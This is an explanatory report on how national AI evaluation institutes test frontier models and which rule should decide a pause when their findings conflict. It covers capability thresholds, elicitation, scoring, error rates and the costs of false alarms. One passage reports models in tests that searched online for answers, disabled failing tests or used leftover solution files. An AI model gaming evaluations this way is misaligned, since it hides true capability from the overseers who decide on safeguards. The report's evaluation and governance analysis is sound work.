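# Deciding whether to pause a frontier AI model when national evaluators disagree

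## Who tests frontier models, and the four rules for settling a disagreement

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as Claude Mythos 5 from the US developer Anthropic. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier models by what they can do, not by a set number of parameters or amount of training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

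Several governments now run institutes that test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. These institutes differ in their tests, budgets and access to the models, and they can reach different conclusions. One may conclude that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, while another tests the same model and finds no evidence of this. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer must pause the model, and it helps to have agreed beforehand on how to make that decision.

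An institute's finding is its conclusion about whether a model has crossed a given danger level. A positive finding means that the model has crossed the level. A negative finding means only that the institute did not show that the model has crossed it, which is much weaker than showing that it has not.

### Capability thresholds

The danger level here is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or a pause. Developers write most of these thresholds themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies and finds capability thresholds in nine.

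OpenAI's framework, for example, defines its biology thresholds fairly precisely. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It reaches a higher threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

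Cyber thresholds can be much looser. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, defines its threshold as "When an AI's capabilities could facilitate cybersecurity threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures." Read literally, this covers almost any model that writes good code. Two competent teams could apply it to the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. Some companies try to avoid this problem by using numbers. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, arguing that they are more flexible while the science is young.

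The law has not set a common threshold either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

The US government sets one threshold of its own, for cyberattack ability, but keeps it secret. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines how much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The benchmarking behind that decision is classified. Unless the US government shares it, a foreign institute cannot know whether its own cyber finding concerns the same level of ability.

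### What a pause can stop

A pause can halt a model's training, its release, or its deployment to more users after release. A developer under a release pause can keep training the model and using it in-house. A training pause stops the model from becoming more capable but does not by itself affect copies already in use.

Under OpenAI's framework, the kind of pause depends on which threshold a model reaches. A model at "High" cannot be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Meta's policy is to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

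Other companies commit to only one kind of halt. METR counts nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI appear only on the first list, and Magic and NVIDIA only on the second. If an international rule required a "pause" without saying what must stop, Amazon's existing commitment would cover only deployment and NVIDIA's only development.

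A pause of wider deployment can also be partial. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by non-US nationals to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by disabling access to both (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026), though the model stayed closed to other organisations for a time.

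### Who tests, and who can stop a model

The main public tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in revised form. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure a model's underlying ability and not just how reliably it refuses.

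CAISI can only advise, and lately it has been in a weak position to do even that. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the May agreements use the older name.

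A second American channel runs through the NSA. Under the June executive order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The objection is hard to answer because so few documents are public. When the administration finished the test framework in August, an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). It later declined to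 give key documents on the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Yet the US government can restrict a model when it wants to. The order against Anthropic came ten days after Trump signed the executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing, and it rested instead on export-control law. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company claimed to have broken through Mythos's safeguards, the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, and when Anthropic did not, Lutnick sent his letter. In that account, the company's claim prompted the government to act, and there is no mention of a finding by CAISI. Anyone designing a rule around institutes' findings should remember that a government with such powers can act without waiting for its own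 testers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money than CAISI but cannot compel developers to submit their models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined twice within a month in the autumn of 2026. At the time, the White House wanted American review to come first, but it has since dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If an institute doesn't receive a model, it has no finding to contribute under any of the four rules.

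The European Union's AI Office is the exception among the institutes because it is part of the European Commission, which has enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (Article 92) and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93). These powers apply from 2 August 2026. They let the Commission keep a model from customers in Europe, but give it no comparable power over a training run in California or sales in Japan.

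The institutes share a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, whose work is technical. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which covers how to define a test's aim, make results comparable, improve elicitation (the prompting, tools and other effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do) and keep proper logs. Members plan more guidance, particularly on AI agents.

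China is not a member of the network. It has its own institutes, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which co-led the World Internet Conference's report with researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge. The report makes recommendations similar to those of Western institutes: testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and having a way to shut a system down where the harm could be hard to reverse. However, it is a scholarly document and states that it does not represent any country. There is no established channel for sharing findings between Beijing-AISI and the network's ten members, whether about a Chinese model or a Western model that Chinese researchers have tested.

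No agreement yet gives any group of institutes joint power to pause a model. The network's published work concerns measurement, and the American and British institutes cannot give it a power they lack. Diplomacy has not created that power either. In the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian and the United Nations convened its 193 member states in Geneva. Brookings titled its assessment of that summer *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries found evident gaps even in the exchange of risk information across borders, a far more modest form of cooperation.

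Any rule for combining findings would therefore depend on developers or governments to enforce it. Once the rule exists, developers could write it into the halting conditions of their own policies, or government bodies that already have legal powers, such as the Commission and the Commerce Department, could promise to use those powers according to the outcome.

### Four rules, one example

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a new model, and five institutes test it against the same cyber threshold. Two report positive findings, and three, including the institute of the developer's home country, report negative ones. The pause under consideration would apply to the model's release.

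Under the strictest-finding rule, all the institutes report and the most severe finding is the outcome. Two institutes have found that the model crosses the threshold, so the developer must hold it back. One positive finding against four negative ones would have had the same effect.

The single-finding trigger is designed to pause a model quickly. The first positive finding to pass a credibility test starts an immediate pause, which the other institutes can later confirm or lift. In this case, the release stops as soon as the earlier of the two positive findings passes the test.

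Under a majority rule, a pause follows only if more than half of the institutes report a positive finding. Two out of five is one short of a majority, so the developer may release the model.

Under the lead-authority rule, the home country's institute decides, while the others advise or object. The home institute's finding is negative, so the release goes ahead despite two objections.

In symbols, let *n* be the number of institutes and *k* the number of positive findings. The strictest-finding rule and the single-finding trigger both produce a pause when *k* ≥ 1 (for the trigger, *k* counts only findings that pass the credibility test). The majority rule produces one when *k* > *n*/2. Under the lead-authority rule *k* is irrelevant, because only one institute's finding counts. The majority and lead-authority rules happen to agree in the example, and a small change in the findings is enough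 to separate them:

| Findings of the five institutes | Strictest finding | Single-finding trigger | Majority | Lead authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positive, home institute negative | Pause | Pause, open to lifting | No pause | No pause |
| Three positive, home institute negative | Pause | Pause, open to lifting | Pause | No pause |
| One positive, from the home institute | Pause | Pause, open to lifting | No pause | Pause |

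Under both the strictest-finding rule and the single-finding trigger, shown in the first two columns, one credible positive finding is enough for a pause. The two rules differ in when the pause starts and whether anyone can lift it.

Suppose the first positive finding arrives and passes the credibility test on day 8 of a 30-day round of testing, and the last institute reports on day 30. The trigger starts the pause on day 8, while the strictest-finding rule starts it only after the last report, on day 30. The gap may matter little for an unreleased model if the developer has agreed to wait for every report. For a model that is still in training or already has users, it means 22 more days of training or use after an institute has found a crossing.

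Under the strictest-finding rule, the outcome is final in that the three institutes with negative findings cannot outvote the other two to lift the pause. It lasts until something changes, such as the developer adding safeguards that satisfy the institutes or a new round of tests giving different findings. A pause under the trigger is provisional, and its effect depends greatly on how many institutes must agree to lift it. If three of the five are enough, the three negative institutes in the example may end the pause after a few weeks, and the developer gets the same result as under the majority rule, but later. If all five must agree, the two positive institutes can keep the pause in place for as long as they stand by their findings, so the trigger has the same effect as the strictest-finding rule, except that the pause starts earlier.

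## Checking whether two findings really conflict

The five institutes in the example all tested the same model against the same threshold, so their disagreement was real. In practice, findings often differ because, for example, one institute tested an earlier version of the model, gave it less computing power or marked its answers more strictly. A vote cannot correct for these differences, and it could lead to a pause based on a coding error.

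Whoever applies the rule should therefore make five checks first:

1. Did the institutes test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off?
2. Did they use the same wording of the threshold?
3. Did they put similar effort into elicitation, with a similar budget?
4. Did they score the results in the same way?
5. If so, do they disagree about what the results mean?

A decision rule is necessary only if the two findings still conflict after the first four checks. Doing the checks in this order saves work, because there is little point in comparing scores from different models.

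The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran into this problem in October and November 2024, when they all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, as a trial run for their new network. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the US 96.4%, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams then compared their code and logs. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the gap came from different limits on output length and different ways of extracting the final answer. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US.

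On a second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, debugging could not remove the gap between the teams' scores. The benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer. Singapore scored 77.5, the UK 73.3 and the US 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. With a capability threshold of 80, the US would have reported a positive finding and the others negative ones, and under a majority rule the developer could have released the model.

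### The same model and safeguards

Two institutes can test a model of the same name but use different versions of it or run it differently. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American evaluator CAISI ran the model on its own servers. It used a compressed version because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that neither the compression nor its set-up had damaged the model. It warns that tests through a commercial provider might give different results.

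The ten-member network (NAAIMES) recommends a similar comparison in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July. The network also asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting, and with those records the first check takes minutes.

Two institutes can report different results for the same model and both be correct if one tested it with the developer's filters and the other without. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without these filters, known as system-level safeguards, but left the models' own training to refuse in place. That setup suits testing against a capability threshold. An institute that tests the public version, filters included, measures what an ordinary user can get out of the model.

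Even the form of the request can change the result. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of the ten tasks that required it to build working exploits. An institute that only asked questions would therefore report fairly good safeguards, even though another would find almost none by giving the model exploit-building tasks.

### The same threshold

An institute's finding can depend on whose threshold it uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's is based on consequences, and is met when a model helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's February 2026 policy has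 no cyber threshold, and Anthropic had put off defining one in an earlier version.

A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. If one institute tested that model against OpenAI's threshold and another tested it against Google DeepMind's, they would report opposite findings and both be right. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" level, so there is nothing to compare it with.

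Anterola and colleagues propose translating the cyber and biological thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). The harm that a model adds is the difference between this product with the model (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0), summed over all types of attack:

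added harm = Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

They then multiply by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 when access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. Applying a factor of 0.25 for release to vetted customers only reduces the added harm to $50 million. Two institutes that agree about the model's abilities could therefore reach opposite findings if they assume different kinds of release.

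Small disagreements about each stage of an attack can also produce a large disagreement about its expected harm. An attack usually has several stages, and Anterola and colleagues calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of the stages, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If one evaluator gives each of five stages an 80% chance and another gives each 90%, their estimates for the whole attack are 33% and 59%, which nearly doubles the expected harm.

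The method is most developed for cyber risk, but even there it can't yet settle a dispute. Its parameters are the researchers' own illustrative estimates. Its baseline relies on an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they replace expected harm with a test of whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress. They think this test covers the wording of all three companies.

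The method would be useful in an argument between institutes because they would have to say which number they disagree about. An international rule needs one threshold that every institute tests against, even if developers keep stricter ones of their own.

### The same effort and budget

CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An institute that had not found the prompt would have reported that the same model was weaker at maths.

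The network's later joint tests examined such effects more systematically. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a 2025 exercise on nine languages besides English, which mostly concerned safeguards and the use of AI models as graders. Another 2025 exercise, more directly relevant to cyber thresholds, tested AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps on their own. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* how the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open models hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time.

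Some settings mattered less than the testers expected. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) hardly raised success rates. One model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder puzzles, but it had mostly wasted them. Going from five attempts per puzzle to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random. Seah and colleagues call it Model E in their analysis but Model F in their summary, and other institutes need the logs to resolve errors like this.

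Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, were a bigger worry. On one benchmark they appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable model could probably have worked around them, but the measured success rates may still be too low. Seah and colleagues also caution that larger token budgets may matter more for stronger models, so 2.5 million tokens may not be enough for a frontier model today.

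More effort can also make a score too high. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result may fit the prompts to those questions. NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen until the end. This is sound advice, but the document covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps real people, which matter most for many cyber and biology thresholds.

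### The same scoring

Prompts may have to differ between models for each to do its best, but NAAIMES holds that the scoring should always be the same. The agent exercise shows how much the scoring method can matter. On one set of 79 hacking puzzles, one model had mixed results across attempts on 45 puzzles, and the other had mixed results on 39. These puzzles all count in full if a puzzle is scored as solved after at least one success in ten attempts, but many add very little if the score is the average over attempts.

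AI graders bring in another difference. On the French tasks in the same exercise, two grading models disagreed with human annotators in 10 to 34% of cases, depending on the grader and the type of risk. Graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

An institute can rescore saved outputs without running the model again, so this check takes little effort if everyone keeps full logs and shares them. Sharing is harder when the logs contain instructions for carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but, according to AISI's summary, would withhold sensitive cyber and biological datasets. Institutes that expect to settle disputes will need a secure way to share this material with each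 other.

They should also establish who ran the test. Adan and colleagues found that in the whole network's three published joint exercises, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three, though the records may be incomplete. An institute that translates or annotates another's results does useful work, but its agreement is not a second finding. Smaller collaborations may give more institutes practical experience. For example, for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly tested how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks.

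### DeepSeek V4 Pro: one model, four measurements

In the spring of 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) reads DeepSeek's own data as showing that the model trails the best closed models by about two months, but CAISI's tests put the gap at about eight months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a gap of five months on narrow cyber tasks and a larger one on simulated networks. Its results for GLM-5.2 help explain the differences.

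| Model | Tester and tasks | Performs about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as read by CAISI | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
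| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

The gap between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's comes largely from the choice of tasks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, so a faulty copy of the model is an unlikely explanation. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro does at least as well as Opus 4.6 in mathematics but falls behind on hacking puzzles (32% against 46%), abstract reasoning (46% against 63%) and translating software between programming languages (44% against 60%). The tasks in the last two tests are not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on them. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that favor its model, or public questions may have leaked into its training data, but we can't tell which from CAISI's numbers. CAISI chose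 its tests before seeing the results, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro and AISI's five-month lag measure different things. CAISI's figure covers five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), while AISI's covers only cyber. CAISI gave no separate cyber lag for V4 Pro, and it estimated the model's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. For GLM-5.2, CAISI did report cyber separately, and its result matched AISI's on narrow tasks, with the model level with Opus 4.6 and four months behind. CAISI's lag for GLM-5.2 across all domains was six months. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement over V4 Pro would also disappear if both institutes measured the same thing.

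The choice of task also affects results within cyber. AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, while its main simulated network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the cyber frontier at the time. This suggests a lag of more than seven months, so AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models (down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025) fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

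Token budgets are harder to compare because the institutes may count tokens differently. CAISI allows 1 million "weighted" tokens for a hacking puzzle. Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or reread, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, but rereads its notes so often that its total input reaches 20 million. It has used only 692,000 weighted tokens, but its raw total is about eight times the 2.5 million that AISI allows per attempt on its narrow tasks.

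The token budget probably explains little of AISI's five-month figure. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model as before. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. CAISI reports no similar check, so the effect of its budget on its eight-month figure is unknown.

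All these figures measure how far a model lags behind the frontier, not whether it has crossed a threshold. A model eight months behind the frontier has still crossed a threshold if the frontier crossed it a year ago. A better example would be a published case of two national institutes reaching opposite findings on the same threshold, but none has surfaced. Unpublished cases may exist, since institutes often test models before release and don't have to publish the results.

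### When the disagreement is about judgement

Institutes can disagree even when they have identical data. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same 32-step network attack. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

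Two institutes could disagree about whether a model that attacks a simulated network crosses OpenAI's High threshold. One could point out that the model carried out the attack from start to finish without help. The other could reply that the threshold concerns "reasonably hardened targets", while the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. More testing on the same network wouldn't settle the matter, because the institutes disagree about what the test represents. A decision rule is the right tool for resolving that disagreement. NAAIMES's guidance won't help them, because it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

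Positive findings are usually stronger evidence than negative ones, and a rule that simply counts findings gives them too little weight. A success shows that the model can do the task, but testers may fail only because they stopped too early or used poor tools. If Kimi K3 completes the attack one time in ten, an institute that tries three times will see no success 73% of the time, and one that tries ten times will see none 35% of the time.

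Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more generally, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. In their example, an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a cyber benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

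A calculation shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose that an institute detects 60% of real crossings and mistakenly reports one for 5% of the models that have not crossed. A positive finding multiplies the odds of a crossing by 0.60/0.05, or 12. A negative finding multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Starting from even odds, one positive and one negative finding together leave the odds at about 5 to 1 in favour of a crossing. (This assumes that the two institutes' errors are independent, and often they won't be.)

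The positive finding loses its advantage if the test often gives false successes. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may cheat. NAAIMES lists models that searched for answers online, disabled failing tests or found solution files left in the environment. If such problems raised the rate of mistaken positives to 40% at both institutes, the two findings in the calculation would cancel out exactly. An institute with a positive finding should therefore read the transcripts of its successes before anyone pauses a model because of them.

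How often a model answers sensitive questions can also be a poor guide to the harm it could do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But the benchmark measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A long, confident and wrong answer would count against the safeguards but would not meet OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which requires that the model give a novice real help towards a weapon.

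A negative finding is more convincing when the institute shows that its test can detect the ability in other models. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's result is therefore better evidence that it lacks the ability than a zero on a test that no model has passed.

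## What false alarms and missed crossings cost, and how each rule trades them

When findings still conflict after these checks, the decision rule can either pause a model that has not crossed the threshold (a false alarm) or fail to pause one that has (a missed crossing). A rule that pauses more readily misses fewer crossings but raises more false alarms, so choosing between the four rules requires some idea of how much harm each error does.

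The damage from a false alarm is whatever people lose because a harmless model is on hold. The damage from a missed crossing is the harm that a pause would have prevented, minus the losses the pause itself would have caused. This excludes harm that would have happened anyway, for instance because attackers could use a rival's model.

### What a false alarm costs

Lost revenue is the easiest part to estimate. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $185 million a day for the whole company, an upper bound on the revenue that delaying one model could cost. Over a 30-day pause, the bound is about $5.5 billion.

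In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under an order that lasted 18 days. At the second quarter's rate of revenue, $11.6 billion for the quarter, the order cost the company at most $2.3 billion. The real figure is probably far lower, because all of its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

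FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts made before and after the order. The central forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The low end of the range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, but at least half of that drop was reversed once the government lifted the order. These are forecasts, not measured losses, but they suggest that a short pause costs a large developer much less than its daily revenue times the number of days. A small company with one product would have less to fall back on.

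Revenue also overstates the loss to the world, because customers who switch to a rival pay the rival instead and keep working. They lose only the difference between the two models, though that can matter a great deal in computer security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the June order because it took the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that many companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and had limited time to do so before attackers put such models to full use. The executives had a commercial interest, and outsiders can't easily check their claim that no real risk justified the order. But a model that finds flaws for attackers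 also finds them for defenders, so a false alarm over a strong cyber model does a lot of harm. Scientists also lose time when they lose access to a better model.

A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. Fortune (2026) suggested during the June halt that foreign customers might move to models built in their own countries and that OpenAI might reconsider its next release. Rivals gain more from a longer pause. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so a two-week pause changes little, but a six-month pause could let a model with weaker safeguards catch up.

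The hardest harm to measure is the loss of trust in later alarms. Much of the testing is voluntary, and a lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer that thinks the government's tests are inaccurate would keep cooperating. But *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that when the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its models before release. A government that can halt a product may get cooperation whether or not the developer trusts its tests. Most institutes can't halt a product, so cooperation with them depends much more on their tests being accurate.

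### What a missed crossing costs

California's SB 53 gives a rough idea of where catastrophic harm begins. It covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). There is no comparable upper limit. In its listing documents, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in such documents, so the warning doesn't indicate how likely the harm is.

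Most missed crossings would not end in catastrophe, so the calculation should use expected harm. The numbers here are invented. If a false alarm costs $1 billion in total, a missed cyber crossing that adds $200 million of expected harm costs a fifth as much. A missed biological crossing with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and one with a 10% chance costs a hundred times as much. The ratio between the costs of the two errors can therefore vary 500-fold from one threshold to another.

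False alarms and missed crossings differ partly in how easily people can undo them. A developer can end a false alarm by releasing the model, which stops most of the losses. A developer can also correct some missed crossings late, by switching off a model that runs on its own servers. But nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or a pathogen that is already spreading. The cost ratio for the same threshold should therefore be higher when the developer plans to publish the weights.

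A missed crossing can also affect other companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer's model has dangerous abilities without comparable protection, provided the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

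### The error rates of each rule

An institute's detection rate, *d*, is the probability that it reports a positive finding when the model has crossed the threshold. Its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that it reports one when the model has not. Suppose five institutes each have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent. These rates are hypothetical.

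If one positive finding is enough for a pause, the rule misses a crossing only when all five institutes miss it, which happens with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But all five must also be right about a harmless model for it to go ahead, and the probability of that is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The rule therefore pauses 41% of harmless models. For higher quotas, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least *q* positive findings out of *n*, where *p* is *d* for a model that has crossed and *f* for one that has not:

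P(at least *q*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *q* to *n*

The last two columns of the table apply the results to 1,000 models, of which 100 have crossed the threshold.

| Positive findings needed for a pause | Crossings detected | Harmless models paused | Missed crossings per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five (strictest finding, single-finding trigger) | 99.97% | 41.0% | 0.03 | 369 |
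| Two of five | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.7 | 73 |
| Three of five (majority) | 94.2% | 0.9% | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.001% | 67 | 0.01 |
| A single authority (lead authority) | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |

A single authority produces more false alarms and more missed crossings than a rule requiring two or three of the five institutes to support a pause. If the institutes are equally good, no weighting of the two errors can justify leaving the decision to one of them. Requiring all five to agree gives each government a veto over a pause, so two in three dangerous models go ahead.

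With one of five, nearly four in every five pauses are false alarms. With a majority, about one in thirteen is. Developers and ministers who had watched four harmless models out of five sit through a pause would soon stop taking the next alarm seriously. (False alarms may be shorter and cheaper under the single-finding trigger, where the other institutes can lift them.)

### When a pause is worth its cost

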